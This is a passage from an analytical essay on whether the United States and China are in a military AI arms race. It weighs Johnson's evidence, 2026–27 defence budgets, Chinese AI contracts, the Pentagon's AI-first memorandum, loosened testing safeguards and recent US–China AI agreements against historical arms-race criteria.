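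This seems to fit the last row of the table of expectations, a build-up driven by domestic interests, because the programme kept growing after the threat had shrunk. Other evidence supports that reading. Some Air Force commanders wanted several thousand missiles, and Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. The Air Force had also built up its bomber force in the mid-1950s, eventually to more than 2,500 aircraft, partly in response to a "bomber gap" that turned out to be false too.

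McNamara gave a different explanation in a 1967 speech. He said that in 1961 the United States had to insure itself against the missiles the Soviet Union could build, and that with more accurate information about Soviet plans it would not have needed so large an arsenal. On his account, the United States was reacting to the forces its rival might have in the future, so news about the rival's current forces did not change much. McNamara had his own decisions to defend, but his explanation is plausible because a missile programme takes years and a government has to guess what it will face when the programme is finished.

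The missile gap also fits the idea that talk of an arms race can help to start one. A false estimate of Soviet missile strength helped to produce a real American advantage, and the Soviet Union then built well over a thousand intercontinental missiles by about 1970. It had other reasons to build them, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, so the American build-up was probably only one cause.

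Both cases suggest that the invented probabilities overstated how much the test can show. Britain had ordered four of its eight ships because it wrongly suspected Germany of building in secret, and it still completed them. If governments in real arms races seldom cut back, the probability of a cut after a rival's restraint might be 0.2 instead of 0.5. A cut would then multiply the odds of an arms race by 2, not 5, and raise belief in one from 50% to 67%. A failure to cut would barely change that 50%, since its probability would be 0.8 in an arms race and 0.9 under domestic interests. A continued build-up in military AI after reassuring news would therefore be weak evidence that the rival was only an excuse.

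### Grading the evidence in Johnson's work

Johnson's 2019 article and 2022 chapter draw on five kinds of evidence, which differ greatly in how much they reveal about an arms race.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | Value for deciding whether there is an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' statements | Robert Work, Ted Cruz, Daniel Coats | Very low |
| Strategy documents | China's 2017 AI plan, the Pentagon's first AI strategy | Low |
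| Announced programmes | Project Maven, Russia's robotics target | Moderate, if money follows and the programme answers a rival's move |
| Projected capabilities | Drone swarms, submarine detection | None, though they matter for how dangerous a race would be |
| Fielded systems | Harop, South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry weapon | High in principle |

The officials Johnson quotes mostly make claims about how important AI will be. Work, whose remarks Johnson uses in *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*, said, "we can't prove it, but we believe we are at an inflection point". In the 2022 chapter, Johnson quotes Senator Cruz's warning that losing leadership in AI to China or Russia could have "grave implications for national security". Officials would say such things in an arms race, but also to win support for a budget. The statements are better evidence that Washington felt threatened, which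 is mainly how Johnson uses them in 2022.

Strategy documents take more effort to produce than speeches, but they are still statements of intent. Johnson acknowledges that the Pentagon's AI strategy left details of funding and implementation "mostly absent", but he is less careful elsewhere. The 2019 article attributes a 2016 national plan for AI research to the Defense Department, although its endnote lists a White House science council as the author. The 2022 chapter reports that China's 2017 plan was "targeting more than US$150 billion in government investment". The plan's figure of one trillion yuan, about $150 billion, was a target for the size of the AI industry by 2030, not a commitment of government money. Both errors make the evidence look more like a state-funded military build-up than it was.

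Announced programmes can be good evidence of an arms race when they respond to something a rival did, but Johnson's best-known example, Project Maven, does not point clearly to China. The missile launchers it was meant to help find were North Korean and Russian. Russia's robotics target was mostly about remote control. A better example in the 2022 chapter is a proposal by DIUx, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, to restrict Chinese investment in American technology companies. Johnson describes the proposal as a response to Chinese interest in AI, but because it concerned investment, it shows rivalry over technology and not a build-up of weapons.

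Johnson comes closest to describing action and reaction when he warns that American restrictions on Huawei and Chinese chipmakers could feed a security dilemma. He adds that such dynamics "continue to manifest in other military technologies", listing missile defence, hypersonic weapons and anti-satellite weapons. He does not identify a comparable sequence of moves in AI.

Much of Johnson's 2019 article is projection. He cites Scharre's suggestion that the United States might one day field "billions of tiny, insect-like drones", and he expects AI combined with new sensors to make submarines easier to find. A forecast about a weapon cannot show that anyone is building it because of a rival, though an arms race in such weapons would be dangerous if the forecasts are right. Johnson set out to separate proven capabilities from speculation, and he often marks the speculation with "could" or "in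 theory", but the warnings in his conclusion still rest mainly on it.

Fielded systems are the most valuable evidence, because a government that has bought, tested and deployed a weapon probably had a reason to. Johnson could cite few in 2019. He called Israel's Harop the only operational loitering munition and wrote that safe and reliable autonomous systems "for now generally do not exist". The SGR-A1, which he describes in 2022, guards South Korea's border against North Korea. Neither weapon is part of the rivalry between the United States and China. The remotely piloted tanks he mentions were Russian, and he found that neither China nor the United States had fully integrated AI into its forces.

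Johnson's sources also contain two figures on growth, which bear on the question more directly than most of his quotations. World spending on military robotics tripled between 2000 and 2015, growing about 7.6% a year. That is below Wallace's threshold of 10%, and a world total cannot show which countries were reacting to which. Pentagon spending on AI contracts was flat from 2012 to 2017. These figures were the best evidence Johnson had about the pace of the build-up, and they suggest there was no arms race in those years, although neither is strong evidence against one that might have started later.

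Johnson's strongest evidence for an arms race is the influence of American programmes on early Chinese thinking about military AI, because it concerns timing and names a particular American initiative. But it covers only American influence on China, and it concerns what Chinese strategists wrote rather than what their armed forces bought. To show an arms race, he would also have needed evidence of Chinese purchases that followed American ones, and of American purchases that followed those.

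Reviews of his 2021 book do not fill this gap. Reinhold and Reuter (2022), in *Johnson, J. (2021). Artificial Intelligence and The Future of Warfare*, note that the book aims to separate "proven capabilities and applications from mere speculation", as the 2019 article does. The publisher's page quotes them praising the book's "good and comprehensive perspective" on nuclear power and stability. It also quotes Augusto Dall'Agnol on the clarity of Johnson's technical explanations and Mark Grzegorzewski on his attention to how AI affects intelligence and, through it, a state's perceptions. In an endorsement, Major General Mick Ryan calls the recommendations "evidence-based".

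Publishers choose review excerpts to sell books, so the absence of criticism in them means little. None of the quoted reviewers assesses whether Johnson's evidence shows one country arming because of another. They had no particular reason to, because the book is mainly about nuclear stability.

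## What spending, procurement and deployment show

Johnson's spending figures end in 2017, and Scharre's estimate that AI made up 0.7% of the American defence budget is for 2020. In April 2026, the Trump administration detailed a much larger defence budget request of $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), that was 42% more than the year before. The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops drones and other uncrewed systems, rose from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

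Growth like that would easily pass Wallace's threshold, but these are requests, and Congress has agreed to much less.

### What Congress has agreed to

The administration wanted $1.15 trillion through the annual budget and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In June, two senior Republican senators already doubted that such a bill could pass (Freedberg, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026). In December, House and Senate negotiators released a compromise annual defence policy bill that authorises $1.141 trillion and leaves out the $350 billion (The Defense Post, *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits*, 2026). The bill still needed final votes at that point. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress provides the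 money in separate appropriations bills.

The growth rate of the American defense budget depends on what counts as the 2026 budget. Bloomberg's figure of 42% implies a 2026 total of about $1.055 trillion, which seems to include roughly $150 billion of one-time money from a 2025 reconciliation law. An unsigned budget guide, *PB27 · Department of War · Inside Analysis*, leaves one-time money out of both years and puts growth in the annual budget request at 28%, which implies a 2026 figure of about $0.9 trillion.

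| 2027 figure | 2026 figure | Growth | Growth after 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full request, $1.5 trillion | With one-time money, $1.055 trillion | 42% | 38% |
| Compromise bill, $1.141 trillion | With one-time money, $1.055 trillion | 8% | 5% |
| Compromise bill, $1.141 trillion | Without one-time money, $0.9 trillion | 27% | 23% |

The same bill therefore falls well below or well above Wallace's 10% threshold, depending on which of the two valid comparisons is used. Actual spending probably grows more evenly than either suggests, because the Pentagon is slow to use one-time money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the earlier reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed.

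### The 24,000% rise

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* put the funding increase for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at 24,070%. The arithmetic is correct, but the percentage compares one small office's budget with a fund for the whole Pentagon. An official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 request "consolidates" the money for all uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance. In 2026 most of that money was in other parts of the budget.

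Comparing drone and counter-drone spending as a whole is more useful. For 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. For 2027 it asked for $74.6 billion for the two combined, about 4.5 times as much. Executive Gov described the increase as a tripling, which implies a 2026 figure nearer $25 billion. The difference may come from what each count includes, since the 2027 total also covers some munitions and a new type of combat aircraft. Either increase is steep, but far smaller than the 242-fold rise in the group's own budget.

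The Pentagon would also have had up to five years to spend the group's money. Spread evenly over five years, the $53.6 billion comes to $10.7 billion a year, less than the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026. But officials planned to spend more in the early years and could have spent it all within two years, at $26.8 billion a year. The Pentagon often spends ordinary weapons money over several years too, so comparing the even split with the 2026 request probably understates the increase.

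Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion the Pentagon wanted for the group was in its annual budget request. The rest was in the $350 billion package that the compromise bill leaves out. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its own bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including $3 billion in additional money for the group. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the request, the group would get $4 billion, about 18 times its 2026 budget but 7% of what the Pentagon wanted. The committee's bill isn't law, so this amount is uncertain.

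The Pentagon was still seeking money for autonomous and robotic systems in October 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appealed for about $50 billion in reconciliation funds. Oliverio (2026) noted in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that it was unclear whether this was the same money as in the original request.

### Are drones replacing older weapons?

For Huntington, a qualitative arms race consists of replacing old forces with new ones, so the choice between drones and older weapons may be better evidence of one than the total budget. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that without the reconciliation money the department would consider buying fewer expensive traditional weapons to protect spending on drones, which would be the kind of replacement Huntington described.

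The Senate committee instead provided $14 billion for the F-35 fighter, more than twice its $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, and paid for 25 additional aircraft. The $6.2 billion may not include all the drone spending in the armed services' own budgets, but the comparison still supports Scharre's remark that the F-35 is the Pentagon's real priority.

The compromise policy bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also protects older aircraft. It extends a ban on retiring the F-22 fighter, limits cuts to the Reaper drone fleet and authorises multiyear purchases of two other fighters. It sets autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships too. Congress seems to want both old and new forces, the one case in which Huntington thought a qualitative race would significantly raise total spending. But members of Congress also have reasons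 unrelated to China to protect aircraft built or based in their districts.

### How much of the money is for AI?

The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for the group through reconciliation, mostly for hardware and support. The shares below are based on the breakdown Oliverio reported.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
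| Logistics in contested areas | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Collaborative autonomy, which includes software that lets drones work together, is the only item that is clearly military AI. Many of the drones will have some AI on board, but a drone that a soldier steers by radio doesn't need any. The table therefore gives a minimum of 8% and no reliable maximum.

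The Pentagon also requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing, which is unrelated to drones, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). Adding collaborative autonomy brings this to $34 billion, or 2.3% of the $1.5 trillion request. The unsigned budget guide puts all AI spending at $58.5 billion, or 3.9%, and counts $46 billion of it as infrastructure. Both shares are several times Scharre's 0.7%, although his figure covered only research and development.

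Much of this money is also uncertain. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* found a new $4.2 billion programme that had received nothing in 2025 or 2026 and depended entirely on reconciliation. The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy was in the same package. The request shows that the Pentagon wanted to spend far more on AI than in 2020, but it may not get the money.

Spending figures can also understate a build-up. The US Army announced in December 2025 that it would spend $1 billion over two years on about 340,000 small drones, or roughly $2,900 each. The total is less than 0.1% of one year's defence budget. An army could therefore add hundreds of thousands of weapons without visibly changing total spending, so Wallace's threshold works much less well for small drones than it did for battleships and missiles.

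### China's budget and contracts

China's government announced defence budget increases of 7.2% for 2025 and about 7% for 2026. Chinese prices hardly rose in 2025, so the real increase was also close to 7%. That is above the 4 to 5% Wallace considered normal but below the 10% threshold.

Outside estimates of the total are higher because the official budget omits some military spending. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military put the real figure 40 to 90% above the official one, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated $314 billion for 2024. But a larger total doesn't necessarily mean faster growth. If omitted spending is 60% as large as the official budget, and the official budget grows by 7%, omitted spending would have to grow by 15% for the total to grow by 10%. This is possible, but an estimate for a single year can't show whether it happened.

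The best public evidence about Chinese spending on military AI comes from contracts. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, then checked a sample by hand. They counted as AI-related anything that supports the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, from vision models to logistics systems.

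The sums were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That total would buy three F-35Cs, the naval version of the fighter, at the price the Senate committee budgeted for extra aircraft.

The contracts grew fairly quickly. The researchers lacked data for early 2023, so they compared only May to December of each year. The number of awards rose by 20%, from 1,039 to 1,249, although the report gives the increase as 16%. Their value rose by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. This growth is above Wallace's threshold, but that means little because the contracts started from a small base.

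McFaul and colleagues warn that their data exclude classified contracts and may not represent everything the Chinese military buys. The largest and most sensitive AI projects are probably missing. Nobody has compiled the same kind of American contracts in the same way, so the data cannot support a comparison with the United States, including any conclusion that the Pentagon outspends China on AI by a factor of 50 or 100.

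The contracts are better evidence of who sells AI to the Chinese military. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these were founded after 2010. Such companies have commercial reasons to bid, including subsidies, higher profit margins and access to later contracts that are not open to everyone. Their sales could grow even if Chinese officers worried less about the United States, much as American drone companies gain from orders whichever enemy the Pentagon has in mind. As a group, the companies without reported state ownership won the most contracts, 764, but eleven of the fifteen biggest individual winners were state-owned companies and research institutes with military ties.

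### Which purchases respond to a rival?

Some Chinese purchases do seem to be aimed at the United States. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 requests from the same two years for AI-related products. Many were for technology to detect American ships and submarines and to counteract American satellites. Several were for software to recognise submarines by sound or to help torpedoes home in on them. Some of China's neighbours have submarines too, but American ones would be among the greatest dangers to a Chinese fleet invading Taiwan.

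This is better evidence of action and reaction than a speech or a budget total, because it connects a particular purchase with a particular American strength. It is still partly an interpretation, since the researchers inferred the target from what they already knew about Chinese concerns. They acknowledge that sea temperature data and maps of the ocean floor also help fishing and research. In some requests about satellites, they could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital calculations.

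Many other requests had no obvious connection with the United States. The Chinese military wanted software to forecast the weather at sea, translate documents, guard the gates of its bases and check whether phone owners had been gambling. It also wanted AI to help commanders make decisions, partly to compensate for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers. Most projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. This mixture looks more like ordinary modernisation than an arms race, with a few important projects aimed at American forces.

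Replicator was the American programme most clearly aimed at China. The Biden administration launched it in 2023 to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones, particularly for the Pacific. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that it faced immense technological and personnel challenges. The Pentagon requested only $500 million for it in 2025. According to Puresource News, the programme had stalled by 2025 amid criticism from Congress, and late that year the Pentagon folded it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. If fear of China had been the main reason for American drone spending, this programme should have been among the last to stall, although a military can also fail at something it badly wants to do.

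The huge request came later, and officials gave other reasons for it. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. Task & Purpose also mentioned drone attacks that Ukraine and Israel had launched from behind enemy lines. By then the United States was fighting Iran, and an expert told the site that Iranian drones costing $100,000 were destroying radars worth millions. Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) linked the request for drones and air defences directly to that war.

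The timing fits these explanations better than a reaction to Chinese purchases. Both sides could watch the war in Ukraine, so both had reason to buy drones at about the same time without copying each other. Huntington's definition also covers only peacetime build-ups, so weapons that the United States buys to fight Iran would not count towards an arms race. The United States could still use many of them against China later.

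China still features in American reasoning. The Senate committee named it first in a list of "increasingly aligned adversaries" that also included Russia, Iran and North Korea, and set aside $1 billion for security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines. Probasco and colleagues advised Washington to respond to the Chinese requests by investing in deception and in ways to defeat Chinese sensors. This is only a recommendation so far, but if the Pentagon follows it and China then improves its sensors, that would be a clear case of action and reaction in military AI.

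Both countries are also developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside piloted fighters. China displayed some at a military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes money for the American version. The similarity could mean that the rivals are copying each other, or that the two air forces each found the same way to protect expensive pilots and aircraft.

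Domestic interests also play a visible role. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon plans to establish formally by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials were setting deadlines for it by December. Hegseth also commissioned a study of future warfare from Elon Musk, the former politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Former defence officials thought both initiatives invited waste and fraud, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept.

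A supplier who advises the government on future wars has an obvious interest in the conclusions, but may also know the technology well. The command could matter for longer because it will have its own budget and staff, who will have reasons to defend drone spending even if the threat from China shrinks, as the US Air Force defended its missile spending in the 1960s.

### The January 2026 memorandum

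The strongest official language about a race comes from a memorandum that Hegseth sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026. It set out a strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth used the word "race" five times. The phrase "AI arms race" appears once, in a passage about designing systems so that the Pentagon can replace their parts quickly.

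The memorandum does not name China. Hegseth described the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in the American private sector, and wrote that the United States was already ahead of its adversaries. Despite the language of a race, this is closer to ordinary modernisation than to action and reaction. Classified annexes may contain more about particular rivals, but the public text offers little evidence that a Chinese advance prompted the strategy.

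Hegseth's orders are better evidence than the language. He started seven projects, including ones on new ways of fighting with and against AI, on AI agents for planning and carrying out attacks, and on giving leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff. He wanted the first demonstrations within six months. He also wanted new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and made suppliers' ability to do this a main criterion for future purchases.

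The 30-day target could matter more than a lead over China in developing AI. Scharre thought the US military might be five or even ten years behind American companies. If the Pentagon could cut that delay to a month for planning and intelligence software, it would gain far more time than the few months that separate American and Chinese models. Meeting the target would not speed up the building of drones or ships, and a model that reaches an officer's computer in 30 days may take much longer to change how a unit fights.

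Deployment is harder to measure than orders like these. Probasco and colleagues list several decision-support systems, including the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Ukraine's Delta, as signs of a wider trend. All three countries have been at war recently. For China, the researchers had evidence only of requests, not deliveries. The public evidence on deployment therefore shows more about what armies do in wartime than about the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

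### Safeguards

Johnson feared that rivalry would make the United States loosen its rules on autonomous weapons and deploy systems too early. The memorandum supports part of this. Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", in which AI systems do not fully behave as intended. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

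Hegseth had already weakened independent testing in May 2025, when he cut about half the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. He said this would save money and remove duplication. In 2021, by contrast, Kathleen Hicks had ordered a new framework for testing AI. In October 2026 Hegseth asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away".

Some evidence points in the other direction. The acting army secretary said the army was opening its test ranges to more companies, which should mean more trials, though not necessarily independent ones. The compromise defence bill contains provisions on regional test centres and on the leadership of the testing office. It also bars trainee pilots from flying a new training jet, the T-7, until testing and repairs are complete. Congress is evidently still willing to hold back a system it considers unsafe.

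Scharre's team drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, the main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. The directive has never banned autonomous weapons or required a person to approve every attack, so Johnson assumes a stricter rule than the Pentagon had when he worries that human control could be abandoned.

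Hegseth did not mention the directive in the memorandum, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with his strategy. The new board can also waive requirements that are not set by law. Because the directive is only a policy, the Pentagon could weaken the reviews it requires without formally cancelling it.

Hegseth also ordered that new AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, though the order did not last. A government concerned above all with staying ahead of China would hardly want to lose one of the best American suppliers, especially just after demanding the latest models within 30 days. At that moment, the government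 seems to have cared more about domestic politics and about control over how the military could use AI.

Johnson predicted that pressure from less scrupulous rivals would loosen American safeguards. The safeguards have loosened, but it is not clear that this pressure was the reason. Hegseth claimed that the United States was ahead and presented many of the rules as bureaucratic relics or "utopian idealism". A general fear of falling behind may still have helped him justify the changes.

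### Wallace's conditions

Scharre found in 2021 that the competition failed Wallace's condition on spending. With current figures, the result is closer but still negative.

| Condition | Evidence in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending grows by more than 10% a year after inflation | About 5% or 23% in the United States, depending on the 2026 figure, and about 7% in China | Possibly in the United States, not in China |
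| At least two states build up this fast at once | China's official budget is below the threshold | No |
| Military competition between them causes the growth | Some Chinese projects target American forces, while American officials mostly cite Ukraine and Iran for drones | Only partly |
| Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other | Taiwan, export controls and military planning connect the two | Yes |
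| They have roughly comparable capabilities | Each is the other's nearest military rival | Arguably |

The finding that the second condition is not met depends on official Chinese figures. It would change if hidden spending were growing much faster than the published budget.

Wallace's index gives a less definite answer because it multiplies the two growth rates. Two countries that each raise spending by 10% score 100. American growth is either 5% or 23%, depending on how an analyst treats one-time money in a single budget. With Chinese growth at 7%, the score is 35 in the first case and 161 in the second.

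A few more years of data would help show whether the growth lasts. If Congress had approved the full $1.5 trillion for 2027 and then only $1.15 trillion for 2028, American spending would have appeared to grow by 42% and then shrink by 23%. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon official who presented the request, called it a "generational investment", and much of it was meant as a one-time increase. An arms race in Wallace's sense would require American spending growth to continue and China's to speed up.

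Even then, the condition about causes would remain the hardest to meet. CSET's data on Chinese contracts and requests end in December 2024, more than a year before the American drone request, so they cannot show whether China is responding to the new American programmes. China's next few budgets, and the weapons it buys with them, will be much better evidence.

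## Agreements and restraint between the United States and China

If an AI arms race is intractable, as Johnson feared, the United States and China would likely refuse to limit their military AI, or accept limits and then break them. They would likely agree on limits easily if the race is mostly rhetoric, because neither would lose much by accepting them. Their agreements since 2024 can help decide between these accounts, but only where a government gives up something it wants, since even rivals in a fierce arms race will promise not to do things that neither wants to do.

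In 1963, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their capitals, but it limited no weapons and both countries went on building missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. A similar treaty on military AI would be strong evidence against intractability, while a hotline would be very little evidence.

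### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

| Date and place | What they agreed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024, Lima | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Each government's account of the meeting |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Each government's list of results |
| September 2026, Washington | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | Each government's list of results |
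| September 2026, Washington | A military memorandum on crisis communication, "as soon as possible" | A promise to conclude one |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The US treasury secretary's account in a television interview |

None of these is a treaty, and none provides for inspections or penalties. They deal with how people control AI or talk about it, and do not limit what either country's armed forces can build.

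In Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up almost nothing, because the Pentagon had already made this commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy review. China may have given up slightly more. It did not make the commitment until six months after an American official publicly asked China and Russia for it in May 2024, and Johnson thought that China might be tempted to automate retaliation. But there is no public evidence that China planned to do so. The promise does not cover conventional weapons.

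Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House announced both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence". President Trump prefers this name for AI in general, not just for machines far more capable than people. The Chinese list of results, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese also expected the next exchange "in" November, while the Americans expected it "by" November. These differences are small, but negotiators would have had to settle them in a binding text.

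Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such incidents could range from a cyber attack to a collision between drones.

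Qi Haotian, an international relations scholar at Peking University, had suggested a narrower purpose three months earlier. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, wanted officials to use such a channel to find out whether an anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, and to leave the question of blame for later. They would exchange a few basic facts:

- when it happened and which sector it affected;
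- how confident they were about who was responsible;
- any signs of deception;
- what they had done to contain it.

In a crisis as fast as Johnson's "2030 Flash War", officials would have to exchange these facts quickly. Using the channel could also harm a government, because it might have to admit to its rival that one of its systems had failed. Setting up the channel does not show that either government would make such an admission.

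The Shenzhen pledge could be the most restrictive of these agreements, depending on its wording. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described it the day after Trump and Xi met. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions".

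The broad version would rule out drones that choose their own targets. The United States would have to change its policy, since Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons if they pass review. The narrow version would change almost nothing. A general could order an attack by 1,000 autonomous drones and still comply with it, no matter how the drones then chose their targets.

Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This aim is more general than either of Bessent's versions.

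On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint peace declaration. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed it as mostly self-serving and traced its statement about nuclear war to one Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985.

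But Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles two years after their statement. A promise that requires little can therefore come before one that requires real concessions, even though it is poor evidence that such a promise will follow. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* similarly reported that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created because they could help stop disputes from escalating.

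### What they have refused

Governments have held summits on responsible military AI since 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first one, in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but neither the United States nor China did.

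None of these documents was binding, so neither country would have lost much by signing if the competition were only talk. The refusals are therefore slight evidence that it is more than talk. The evidence would be stronger if the Trump administration did not also object to international rules on civilian AI. After the Washington summit, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to Stan.

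Trump took the same position in Shenzhen, telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi was calling for cooperation on safety at the same time. China is part of the reason for Trump's position, since he has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China. But the administration also dislikes international regulation in itself.

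American votes at the United Nations suggest that domestic politics matters a good deal to US policy on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on these weapons with 156 votes in favour. China abstained and the United States voted against it, though it had supported a similar resolution a year earlier under Biden. The reversal followed a change of president, and no particular Chinese weapon explains it. Separate talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva work by consensus, so any participating country can block a treaty.

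Chinese officials sound much keener on rules. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposes that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". It is not clear that this support requires China to give up anything either, because a country that is behind in the most capable models can gain from rules that slow the leader. China has also been less willing to accept specific commitments, as it showed in Seoul.

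Each country prefers its own texts. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, which China has not joined. China has published a position paper and wants the United Nations to write the rules. Qi considers the principles in these texts broadly compatible. If so, the two governments' reluctance to endorse each other's documents may come more from disagreement over who writes the rules than over their content.

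Refusals would be better evidence of intractability if one country had rejected a real limit offered by the other, as Germany did when Britain offered to cancel four capital ships. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly made a comparable offer to give up a military AI programme. The summits show that the two governments can agree on measures that require little sacrifice, but it remains unknown whether either would accept a major one.

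### Export controls on both sides

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, citing Chinese military use as a main reason. But in January 2026 it eased the rules for the H200, a powerful but not leading Nvidia chip, after Trump said the government would take 25% of the revenue. A government that saw the H200 mainly as military equipment would be very unlikely to let its chief rival buy it in exchange for a share of the revenue.

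On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent argued that American technological leadership was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

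Export controls are not themselves an arms build-up, but they can lead a rival to build up its own supply of the restricted goods. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. He had a reason to play down the effects of American policy. His explanation is still plausible, because a government that has lost access to foreign chips once will not want to depend on them again, whether for chatbots or for military planning.

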